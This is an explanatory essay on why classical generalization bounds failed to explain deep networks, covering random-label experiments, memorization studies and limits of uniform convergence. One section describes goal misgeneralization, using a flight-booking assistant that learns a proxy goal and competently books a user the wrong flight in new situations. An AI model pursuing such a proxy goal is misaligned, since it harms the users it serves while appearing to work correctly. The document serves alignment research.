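# Why classical generalization theory failed to explain deep networks, and what that means for theories of AI goals

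## What do theories of generalization and theories of goals try to establish?

In machine learning, generalization means good performance on examples that were not in a model's training data. The word comes from psychology, and *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019) explains it with the example of a dog that learned to sit at its owner's command. The dog has generalized if it also sits when a stranger says "sit". If it responds only to the exact sound its owner makes, it has overfitted, because it has learned an incidental detail of its training along with the command.

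Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when success on training examples carries over to new ones. In its classical results, the more flexible a model is, meaning the more patterns it could have fitted, the weaker a good fit is as evidence that it will predict well on new data. Deep neural networks, the large layered models behind most current AI systems, are flexible enough to fit almost anything, yet they often predict well on new data. Theorists have spent about a decade trying to explain this mismatch. Over roughly the same period, other researchers have developed a theory of goals for AI systems that act. They ask how far such a system's training determines the goal it will pursue in situations not covered in training.

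### The generalization gap

The simplest setting is classification. A learner receives n labeled examples drawn independently from one unknown distribution. Training error is the share of these examples that the trained model gets wrong. Test error is its error rate on new examples from the same distribution, which experimenters estimate with held-out examples. The generalization gap is the test error minus the training error. A model that misclassifies 2% of its training photographs and 7% of new ones has a gap of five percentage points. Training error is easy to measure, so theorists want an upper bound on the gap that holds before anyone has collected a test set.

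The ceiling depends on the hypothesis class H, the set of all functions that the learning method could output. For a neural network of a given design, each setting of the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) gives a function in H. The capacity of H is the number of labelings of the data that its functions can fit.

Suppose first that somebody picks a single function before looking at the data. Each training example is then like a toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with a fixed probability, and over many tosses the fraction that land on "wrong" settles near that probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that training error and test error differ by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples, the chance of a difference of five percentage points or more is below 1.4%.

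Hoeffding's inequality holds for each function taken singly, but a learning method picks its function after looking at the data, so the bound may not hold for the function it picks. Suppose the labels of ten examples are tosses of a fair coin, so that every function is wrong half the time on new examples. Any one function has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels. Among 1,024 functions that guess independently, on average one will match all ten. A function that does has a training error of zero and a test error of 50%.

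The classical remedy is to demand a guarantee that holds for every function in H at once, so that it also holds for whichever one the search turns up. Theorists call this uniform convergence. For a finite class the proof takes one more step, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sets out. The chance that at least one function has a misleading training error is no larger than the sum of the separate chances, which is 2|H|e^(−2nε²), where |H| is the number of functions in the class. Set that equal to a small tolerated failure probability δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H then satisfies

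gap ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

The bound depends only on the logarithm of |H|, so it grows slowly as the class gets larger. For a million functions, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most about nine percentage points. The logarithm is also, up to a constant factor, the number of bits needed to name one function in the class, and theorists later used this interpretation to build description-length bounds.

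Suppose a neural network with one million 32-bit parameters is trained on 50,000 examples. The parameters have 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln|H| is at most 32,000,000 × ln 2, or about 22.2 million. The term ln(2/δ) is negligible, at 3.7 for δ = 0.05. Dividing by 2n = 100,000 gives 222, and the square root of that is about 15. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the network's test error exceeds its training error by no more than about 1,500 percentage points. This bound is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%. Reducing it to 100 points would take about 11 million examples, and reducing it to ten points would take about 1.1 billion. With only 50,000 examples, the theorem can guarantee a ten-point bound only for networks with up to about 45 parameters.

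### Finer measures of capacity

Counting functions is crude. Two networks that differ in the last bit of one parameter count as two functions even if they label every photograph alike, and a class with real-valued parameters is infinite, which makes the formula useless. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proposed counting labelings instead. A class shatters a set of m points if, for each of the 2^m ways of giving them two labels, it contains a function that produces exactly that labeling. The VC dimension, k, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in a plane have VC dimension 3: they can split three points in general position in all eight ways, and no set of four points in all sixteen. With C standing for a fixed constant, the guarantee becomes

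gap ≤ √( C·(k ln(n/k) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

The VC dimension can differ greatly from the number of parameters. Zhao's example is the functions sign(sin(ax)), which have one parameter, a, but an infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough wave can match any labeling of suitably chosen points. For many ordinary classes, though, the two numbers are close. In slides for a master's course, *Machine Learning Theory 2022 Lecture 7*, van Erven (2022) lists linear classifiers among the classes where they are equal, and notes that for networks of rectified linear units, a common type of artificial neuron, the VC dimension grows roughly with the parameter count. He draws the classical conclusion that there must be far more examples than parameters. Replacing |H| with k therefore helps little for a large network.

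In one respect the VC dimension is exactly the right measure. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved that a learner can succeed on a class under every possible distribution of inputs if and only if the VC dimension of the class is finite. But "every possible distribution" includes perverse ones, and photographs of cats are hardly an adversary's choice. Rademacher complexity takes the actual distribution into account. Give each training example a random sign σᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and see how closely the errors of some function in the class can line up with those signs:

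Rₙ(H) = average of [ max over h in H of | (1/n) Σ σᵢ · 1{h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ} | ]

Here 1{h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ} is 1 when the function h gets example i wrong and 0 when it gets it right, and the average is over random samples and random signs. The gap is at most 2Rₙ(H) plus a term that shrinks as n grows. A class that cannot fit random noise has a complexity near zero and a strong guarantee. A class that can fit every labeling contains a function that errs exactly where the sign is +1, so its complexity is about one half, 2Rₙ(H) is about 1, and the guarantee is again vacuous. The random-label experiments showed that real networks come near that extreme on real photographs.

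### The U-shaped curve

Textbooks illustrate this theory with a U-shaped plot of test error against model size. At the left end, the model underfits because it is too small to capture the pattern in the data, and both training and test error are high. As the model grows, both errors fall. Past a certain size, training error keeps falling but test error rises, because the model has begun to fit chance patterns in the training sample. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) describes the classical aim as finding the "sweet spot" at the bottom of the U.

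The usual explanation of the shape is based on bias and variance. If the same model is trained many times, each time on a fresh sample, bias is the distance between its average prediction and the truth, and variance is the spread of its predictions across samples. For squared error, the expected test error is the sum of the squared bias, the variance and the noise in the labels. Stuart Geman and colleagues popularized this decomposition among neural network researchers in 1992 and claimed that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance".

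Bias and variance can fall together, as Neal points out, so decomposing error into the two does not imply a U-shaped curve. Experiments gave solid support for the curve in nearest-neighbour prediction, smoothing splines, decision trees and polynomial fitting, but the evidence for neural networks was thin from the start. In Geman and colleagues' own experiment on handwritten digits, variance fell for the largest networks, where it should have risen. They attributed the fall to convergence problems and perhaps to having stopped training early. The capacity bounds could not supply the missing evidence, because an upper bound limits how badly a large model can do but does not show that it will do badly.

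The theory nevertheless led to firm advice to use a medium-sized model, or to restrain a larger one by penalizing large parameters or stopping training early, and to distrust a perfect fit. Belkin and colleagues quote a textbook warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". Baum and Haussler's *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (1988) gives a rule for matching a network's size to its training data. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of training examples should be about the number of weights divided by the tolerated error rate. For 90% accuracy, that means ten examples per weight, or ten million for the million-parameter network above.

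Some authors defended the bounds while knowing they were far too loose to take literally. Abu-Mostafa and colleagues, in a textbook that Neal cites, argued that the VC bound tends to be equally loose for different models and so can still be used to compare them. This claim is weaker than the bound but more useful, since a designer mostly needs to know which of two models will do better. It is also easy to test, and deep learning cast doubt on it. Practitioners now routinely build networks with more parameters than training examples, train them to nearly zero training error, and get accurate predictions on new data.

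### Goals, and what training leaves open

Theories of goals mostly start from reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program that acts) is in some state, takes an action, and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each such step, and researchers use it to represent a goal. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards given less weight. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses these definitions. A reward function is useful because it ranks the options even in situations that nobody has tried, which a list of past actions does not cover.

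The same behaviour can fit many reward functions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an assistant that learns to book flights for a user, Alice, from two of her past choices. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and it looks for weights that score the flights Alice booked above the alternatives. Her true weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for a night flight. The assistant happens to find 1, −5 and 2 instead.

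| Flight on offer | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| First trip: cost 7, non-stop, night (booked) | −10 | 9 |
| First trip: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| First trip: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| Second trip: cost 8, non-stop, night (booked) | −11 | 10 |
| Second trip: cost 5, one stop, night | −13 | 2 |
| Second trip: cost 7, one stop, day | −12 | 2 |

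Both sets of weights give the highest score to the flight Alice booked on each list, because each list had only one non-stop flight and her dislike of stops determined the choice. Suppose the next list has two non-stop flights, one by day at cost 4 and one by night at cost 8. Alice's weights score the day flight −4 and the night flight −11, so she would prefer the day flight. The learned weights score the day flight 4 and the night flight 10, so the assistant books her the expensive night flight.

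Goal identifiability is the question of whether the available data single out one goal or fit several equally well. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling all of Alice's weights gives a different reward function that ranks every list of flights exactly as before. Skalse and colleagues therefore treat ambiguity as a problem only when the candidates that fit the data lead to different results in the intended use. More data of the same kind may not remove the ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, without further structure, even unlimited observation of an expert's behaviour does not determine the expert's reward function. The identifiability theorems specify exactly how much remains undetermined.

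The ambiguity led to a bad booking because of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use. The assistant had never seen a list with two non-stop flights. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) give a precise condition for the danger. They call a rival to the intended goal a proxy goal, and observe that a training situation gives no signal against the proxy if every policy that is best for the proxy in that situation is also best for the intended goal. Both of Alice's trips were situations of this kind. The risk arises when a system's training consists mostly of such situations but its use does not.

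Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Unlike a program that breaks down on unfamiliar input, the assistant still reads the list, compares the flights and books one without error. Both training examples recorded what Alice really wanted, so the problem did not come from incorrect training data. Saying that the system has a goal need not imply anything about its inner workings. Shah and colleagues require only that its behaviour looks like performing some task well and that it could also have carried out the intended task in the new setting. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a statistical test that compares how probable the agent's actions are if it is optimizing some reward function with how probable they are if it is following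 an arbitrary rule. They diagnose goal misgeneralization when the first probability is higher and the agent earns little of the intended reward.

Shah and colleagues describe the problem in terms familiar from learning theory. Two functions in the same family can score equally well on the training data but behave differently on other data. Which one training produces depends partly on chance and partly on inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well. Classical generalization theory usually assumes that new data come from the training distribution, while work on goals is mostly about data that do not. The two are worth comparing because both concern what training data determine about behaviour on unseen data, and generalization theorists have had decades of experiments against which to check their answers.

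## What did the random-label experiments show?

The classical account could still hold for large networks if training reached only a small part of the hypothesis class. A network might be able to represent highly irregular functions, but stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts parameters in small steps to reduce training error, might never find them. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) by training ordinary networks on data with random labels, so that there was no real relationship between inputs and labels to learn.

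### Training on noise

The experiments used two standard collections of labeled photographs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ImageNet has 1,281,167 larger ones in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, the researchers trained small versions of Inception and AlexNet, two convolutional networks, which pass the same filters over every part of an image. They also trained two plain networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. All four networks had 24 to 35 times as many parameters as training images.

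The researchers trained networks on the true data and on five altered versions of it. Two versions changed the labels. For "partially corrupted labels", the researchers replaced each label, with a fixed probability, by a class drawn at random, and for "random labels" they replaced all of them. The new labels stayed the same throughout training, so a network could in principle memorize them. The other three versions changed the images. "Shuffled pixels" rearranged the pixels of every image in the same way, which destroyed the shapes. "Random pixels" rearranged each image differently. "Gaussian" replaced the images with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the real pixels.

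The networks fitted all of these with the same training settings used for the true data. The regularizers in the table are weight decay and, for the two convolutional networks, random cropping.

| Network | Parameters | True labels: test accuracy with regularizers | True labels: test accuracy without | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 89.05% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
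| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 81.22% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 53.35% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Plain, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.39% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Training accuracy on the true labels was at least 99.8% in every case. Test accuracy after training on random labels was about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

Networks took longer to fit random labels than true ones, but only up to about four times as long. The training error stayed high for a while and then fell quickly. Networks started to fit random-pixel and Gaussian images sooner than random labels on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because noise images are easier to tell apart than photographs from the same class. When only some of the labels were corrupted, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption,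 while test error rose steadily towards 90% as corruption increased. At intermediate levels, networks memorized the wrong labels and still predicted better than chance on the test set.

ImageNet was a harder test, with more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes. A full-sized Inception network fitted 95.20% of them using settings that had not been tuned for the task.

### Switching the regularizers off

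A regularizer is anything added to training to restrain the model. In the classical account, regularizers let a large network behave like a small one, so they were the next candidate explanation. Weight decay penalizes large parameters, dropout blanks out randomly chosen parts of a layer's output during training, and data augmentation supplies altered copies of the training images. On ImageNet the results were:

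| Labels | Augmentation | Dropout | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | yes | yes | yes | 92.18% | 77.84% |
| True | yes | no | no | 92.33% | 72.95% |
| True | no | no | yes | 90.60% | 67.18% |
| True | no | no | no | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Random | no | yes | yes | 91.18% | 0.09% |
| Random | no | no | yes | 87.81% | 0.12% |
| Random | no | no | no | 95.20% | 0.11% |

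Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularization is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization. The last three rows support "not sufficient", because the network still fitted 91% of the random labels with dropout and weight decay on. Whether regularization is necessary is a matter of degree. Removing the regularizers lowered accuracy by 18 points, which nearly doubled the error rate, but 59.80% is still about 600 times better than guessing, so most of the network's success must have another source. Two less explicit restraints also mattered little. Removing batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, lowered the small Inception's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by under four points. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised accuracy by about three points on ImageNet without regularizers and not at all on CIFAR-10.

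AlexNet was an exception. When trained with weight decay, it failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10, although it fitted the true ones perfectly. For that network, a regularizer did restrict which labels it could learn to fit.

### A network with 2n + d weights can fit anything

The paper also proves that, for any n distinct points in d dimensions, a two-layer network of rectified linear units with 2n + d weights can produce any desired output at every point. CIFAR-10 images have 32 × 32 pixels in three colors, so d is 3,072 and about 103,000 weights are enough to fit all 50,000 labels. The networks in the first table had 12 to 17 times as many.

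The network in the proof computes

c(z) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(a·z − bⱼ, 0), with j running from 1 to n.

The vector a has d entries, and there are n thresholds bⱼ and n output weights wⱼ, for a total of 2n + d parameters. We first choose a direction a along which no two data points have the same position, and number the points so that their positions are x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ. We then place one threshold just before each point, so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ < … < bₙ < xₙ. Unit j outputs zero on every point before the j-th and a positive value from there on. The output at the first point therefore depends only on w₁, the output at the second only on w₁ and w₂, and so on, so we can solve for the weights one at a time.

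Suppose three points at positions 1, 2 and 3 should get the outputs 1, 0 and 1, and the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. At the first point, only unit 1 is active, with value 0.5, so we need 0.5 × w₁ = 1, which gives w₁ = 2. At the second, we need 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −6. At the third, we need 2.5 × 2 − 1.5 × 6 + 0.5 × w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 10. The same method finds weights for any other three outputs.

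The theorem says only that suitable weights exist. It took the experiments to establish that ordinary training finds weights that fit noise.

### Why capacity cannot explain the difference

Some bounds on the generalization gap depend only on the hypothesis class, the training procedure and the number of examples. Randomizing the labels changed none of these, so any such bound has the same value for both runs. On random labels, the small Inception network had a training error of zero and a test error of about 90%, so a valid bound must be at least about 90 percentage points. The same value applies to the true labels, where the actual gap without regularizers was about 14 points. No proof can give a tighter bound unless the bound also depends on the labels.

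For networks that fit random labels perfectly, Rademacher complexity is at its maximum and its bound is vacuous. The VC bound is also vacuous, because networks with more parameters than training examples have a VC dimension greater than the number of examples. Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to uniform stability, a property of the training algorithm rather than of the class of networks. Uniform stability is the most that replacing one training example can change the loss, over all possible datasets, so it too has the same value for true and random labels.

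In the first table, among networks trained without regularizers, the one with the fewest parameters had the largest gap between training and test accuracy, about 49 points. Inception, with a third more parameters, had the smallest. This also counts against the weaker claim that loose bounds can still rank models.

The argument does not apply to measures that depend on the labels or the learned solution, since these can differ between the two runs. It also does not rule out uniform convergence over only the networks that training finds on real data.

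If capacity does not explain why some fits generalize and others don't, the training process might. Zhang and colleagues explored this possibility in linear models, where the mathematics is simple. Each step of stochastic gradient descent adds a multiple of one training input to the weights, so training that starts from zero ends at a weighted sum of the inputs. Only one such sum fits every label, and it has the smallest norm (the length of the weight vector) of all the solutions that do. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this kind of solution had a test error of 1.2% without regularization. When the researchers preprocessed the images with a wavelet filter, the error fell to 0.6% even though the norm rose from about 220 to 390. A small norm is therefore at best part of the explanation.

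### Do networks memorize real data too?

Networks that can memorize noise do not necessarily memorize real data. Zhang and colleagues thought they might, writing that these models "may very well make use of massive memorization". Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) by comparing how training proceeds on real data and on noise.

Researchers trained a network 100 times from different starting points, with one pass over the data each time, and recorded how often it got each of 1,000 examples wrong. With real data, it got many examples right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run. With random inputs, the examples differed no more than they would by chance. If the network were memorizing each example separately, all of them should be about equally hard to learn, so the differences on real data suggest that it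 was using patterns that some examples fit better than others.

In a second experiment, Arpit and colleagues randomized the labels of 20% to 80% of the training examples. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then declined as the network fitted the wrong labels. Over the same period, tiny alterations to images changed the network's prediction on a growing share of them, a sign that the learned function was becoming more complicated. They conclude that networks learn simple patterns first and memorize afterwards. They also found that dropout could hinder networks from fitting random labels with little loss of accuracy on real ones, which is consistent with the odd result for AlexNet with weight decay. They say it remains unclear why the patterns learned first generalize.

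Later experiments complicate the division between learning and memorizing, because they show that networks also memorize real data and that this is not always harmful. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained an image network on the true ImageNet labels and added a second output layer to predict random labels from the same internal features. The random labels had no influence on those features, yet the extra layer got about 70% of them right. It failed when attached to an untrained network, so the detail that identified individual images came from training on the true labels. Penalizing this detail raised test accuracy by 1.5 points on ImageNet but lowered it on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes.

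In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) repeated the random-label test on CIFAR-10 with 20 networks that differed only in their random starting points. The networks made mostly the same predictions about unseen images when they were trained on true labels. When they were all trained on the same random labels, their predictions matched on the training images, but they made confident, conflicting predictions on all other images.

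Attri and Guth's measurements of training time partly disagree with those of Arpit and colleagues in 2017, who found that larger noisy datasets need more passes to fit. Attri and Guth found that they need fewer. By their fitted curve, a wide network reached 95% training accuracy on random labels after about 59 passes with 3,125 images and about 36 with 50,000. With true labels, it took about 12 passes on all 50,000 images. Their network had more capacity than it needed, which may explain the difference. Even so, if the network stored each random label as a separate item, adding more labels should not help it fit the rest.

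### Did the experiments contradict the theory?

Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017), in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, argue that these findings don't conflict with statistical learning theory. The theory's upper bounds show that small capacity ensures a small generalization gap, but not that large capacity implies a large one. Its lower bounds do link large capacity to large gaps, but only for specially constructed distributions, which real photographs need not resemble.

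They add that a trained model's generalization gap depends only on the true distribution, the training set and the learned function, not on which other functions the method could have produced. For instance, given 10,000 held-out examples, their bound implies that, with 90% probability, every one of a trillion candidate models has a test error within eight percentage points of its held-out error, whatever the networks' capacity. Such a bound can show that a model predicts well, but it doesn't explain why.

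The objection is logically correct: the experiments did not refute a theorem. But the argument about explanation still holds, because a true theorem that allows a gap of 90 points does not explain why the gap was 14 points.

The original team republished the paper in 2021 as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, with a new survey of progress and more careful claims. The new version said that the findings "pose a challenge" to several traditional approaches, where the first had said that they "rule out" those approaches. It also replaced the remark about massive memorization with the statement that the networks are in principle rich enough to memorize their data. Finally, it stressed that training goes smoothly even when the trained network is useless on new data, so whatever makes networks easy to train cannot be what makes them generalize.

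Zhang and colleagues listed three areas of progress: tighter bounds (including PAC-Bayes bounds), studies of the implicit biases of training algorithms, and the discovery of double descent. They still judged a full mathematical account to be out of reach, and compared the situation to the 1960s, when theorists could explain why the Perceptron, an early linear classifier, generalized. No comparable theorems existed for networks with many layers.

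### Random data and language models

Researchers have since run similar tests on language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-type models on sequences of random tokens. The models memorized small datasets completely, but on larger ones the amount they stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Studies with other set-ups found lower figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for small transformers (the network design behind most language models) trained on random labels. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) report 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter for random binary sequences. All three papers find that capacity grows in proportion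 to the number of parameters.

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters whose training text takes up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly 1/2,000 of the size of that text. If the estimate holds for a model that large, the model cannot fit its training data by memorizing it, unlike the image networks of 2016. In their own experiments on real text, models memorized until they reached capacity, and their predictions on new text improved only after that.

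In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran a language-model counterpart of the experiments with partly corrupted labels, mixing random tokens into the training text of a 124-million-parameter model. The model's loss on clean text rose by 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20% noise. Unlike the image networks, the model hardly learned the noise. It probably lacked the capacity, since even the 5% mixture contained more than ten times as much random information as the model could hold at 3.6 bits per parameter.

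Nguyen and colleagues found that transformers learn how to memorize. Partway through training, they replaced all the random sequences with new ones. Accuracy dropped to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time, and the largest one-layer model could memorize some new sequences after seeing them once. The attention layers, which pass information between positions in a sequence, had learned a reusable way to identify sequences, while other layers stored the sequences' contents.

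Training on noise is also not always as smooth as it was for image networks. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) inserted random tokens, drawn from a set of five, into the training text of models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters. In some runs the loss rose and did not recover, which happened in none of the runs on clean text. Greater depth made this more likely, and it happened to a 35-layer model in 15% of runs with just 5% noise.

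## Can uniform convergence explain the networks that training actually finds?

One natural repair that the random-label experiments left open is to apply uniform convergence only to the functions that gradient descent reaches on real data. If those functions form a small set of simple functions, a guarantee for that set could be tight.

Theorists mostly tried to describe this set by the size of the weights. Two quantities recur in their bounds. One is the distance from initialization, meaning how far training moves the weights from their random starting values. The other is the product of the layers' spectral norms, where a layer's spectral norm is the most that its weight matrix can stretch an input. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a typical bound is

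test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + (product of spectral norms × scaled distance from initialization) / (γ√n)

The margin is how far the network's score for the correct class exceeds its highest score for any other class. The number of parameters no longer dominates the bound, so a huge network could in principle get a good guarantee if training left its weights small.

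### Bounds that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how such bounds change as the training set grows. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, updating the weights after every example. They stopped each run when 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10, which made runs on different amounts of data comparable.

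Test error fell roughly as n^−0.43. The distance from initialization grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of spectral norms grew about in proportion to n. Together these outgrew the √n in the denominator, and two published bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data cuts the test error by more than 60% and makes the bound nearly five times as large. This is a worse fault than being vacuous, because a bound that was a thousand times too large could still shrink with more data, as even the old VC bound does for a fixed network.

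The distance between the weights learned from two independent training sets grew as well, so the growth did not come from measuring distance from the wrong point. The growth also appeared with a different loss function. The bounds behaved better with larger batches (more examples per update), so the growth depends partly on the training method.

### The smallest class that still gives a guarantee

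Perhaps uniform convergence could explain the networks that training finds if we described them by something better than weight norms. To test this, Nagarajan and Kolter defined the class directly as the set of functions that training produces.

Choose a collection 𝒮 of training sets that has a total probability of at least 1 − δ. Let H* be the set of functions that the algorithm learns from the training sets in 𝒮. The tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound is the smallest value, over all choices of 𝒮, of

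max over S in 𝒮 and h in H* of | test error of h − error of h on S |

The maximum covers every pairing of a function with a training set, including pairings where the function was learned from a different training set. A blog post from Locus Lab, Kolter's research group, points out that shrinking H* further, say to a single function, would make the guarantee invalid, because a new draw of training data usually leads to a different function. If the bound over H* is vacuous, so is every two-sided uniform convergence bound for that algorithm and distribution.

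### The flipped-noise example

Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a problem where this happens to a linear classifier. Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two parts. The signal part is 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part is unrelated to the label and has D coordinates, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 32/D, so its squared length is close to 32.

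The weights start at zero, and for each example, training adds the input multiplied by its label y. After n examples, the weights on the signal part are 2n·u, which points in exactly the right direction, so the classifier has learned the true rule. The weights on the noise part are the sum of all the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, so the classifier also retains some information about every training example.

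Suppose n is 100 and D is one million. The signal contributes 2n·u · 2y·u = 4y to the classifier's output on any input. The noise in a new example is almost perpendicular to the stored noise, so it contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.32. For a training example, the stored noise includes the example's own noise vector, which contributes about 32y. For an example with label +1, the outputs are:

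| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | between −1 and 1, almost always | about 4 | right |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 | right |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 | wrong |

An error on a new example would take a deviation of more than 12 standard deviations, so the test error is practically zero. Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set S, while keeping the signals and labels, gives a dataset S′ that is exactly as probable as S, because the normal distribution is symmetric. But the classifier learned from S gets every example in S′ wrong.

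The definition allows us to leave out unlucky datasets with a total probability of at most δ, and they must be the same ones for every function. To separate every S from its S′, we would have to discard one member of each pair, which is half of the total probability. The theorem assumes that δ is at most 1/4, so some pairs remain in 𝒮 together. For such a pair, the classifier learned from S is in H*, its test error is at most ε, and its error on S′ is 1. The tightest bound is therefore at least 1 − ε, even if every classifier in the class has a test error below ε.

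The example also reproduces the growth of the norms. Each of the n training points adds its own noise to the weights, so their norm grows as √n. This growth cancels the √n in the denominator of a norm-based bound, so more data does not improve the guarantee.

### The same failure in a neural network

To see whether ordinary training has this effect, Nagarajan and Kolter used points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units to tell which sphere a point was on. As the number of training points, n, grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and changed its label to match. The new dataset is again as probable as the original, but the network misclassified every point in it.

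Around each training point, the learned boundary between the classes bulged so far that the network misclassified the nearest point on the other sphere. These bulges occupy so little of the space that a random test point almost never lands in one. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale, which makes them generalize, but has "microscopic" irregularities that prevent uniform convergence.

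It is still a conjecture that uniform convergence fails for networks trained on real photographs. The argument requires a dataset that the network misclassifies entirely and that is as probable as the training set. The symmetry of spheres and normal distributions provides one, but nobody has found an exact symmetry of that kind for photographs. The result also leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay or another explicit regularizer.

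### What the defences rescue

The proof relies on the absolute value in the definition. In the bad pairing, the classifier has low test error and high error on S′, whereas a guarantee should rule out low training error with high test error. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, call the bad pairing "not a particularly concerning failure mode". Locus Lab concedes that one-sided bounds would work in these examples, but replies that the existing proof techniques all yield two-sided ones. One-sided bounds can also be circular. Whenever an algorithm generalizes well, its typical outputs form a class with a good one-sided bound, simply because they all have low test error. Establishing the bound that way requires already knowing that the test error is low, which the bound was supposed to explain.

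Zhou and colleagues found a less circular way around this problem. They studied linear regression with a few useful features, a huge number of junk features, and label noise of variance σ². Among the solutions that fit every label exactly, the one with the smallest norm has a test error that approaches σ², the lowest possible. They first confirmed that ordinary uniform convergence cannot show this, because the worst gap between training and test error grows without limit among weight vectors with a norm no larger than that solution's. To test the tightest algorithm-dependent bound, they flipped the signs of the junk features. If there are no useful features, a predictor that fits the label y on the flipped input outputs −y on the original one. It therefore misses by 2y, and its average squared error on the original training data is 4σ². Its test error is σ², so the two-sided bound is at least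 3σ², although the true gap is only σ².

The fix is to count only the functions that have zero error on the training set at hand. This removes the bad pairings, since a function that fails on S′ does not count when S′ is the training set. Leslie Valiant's original 1984 guarantees for learning used the same restriction. With it, Zhou and colleagues proved that the worst test error among solutions with up to α times the smallest possible norm approaches α²σ². A solution with a norm 10% above the minimum therefore has a test error of at most 1.21σ² in the limit. The guarantee requires both a small norm and a perfect fit. Training rarely finds the exact minimum, so a bound that also covers solutions with slightly larger norms is more useful than a bound for the minimum alone.

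Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended this result from one arrangement of features to linear regression on any normally distributed data. Their bound applies to perfect fits from any class of linear predictors, and depends on the class's Gaussian width, a measure of how far the class extends in a random direction. The bound confirms the α² prediction for such data, and also covers solutions that minimize the sum of the weights' absolute values. They claim that norm-based bounds can explain successful fits to noisy data "at least in some settings". Constants are an obstacle to extending the result further, because Zhou and colleagues needed a leading factor of exactly 1, and the best earlier bound of this kind had a factor of 200,000 times the cube of a logarithm.

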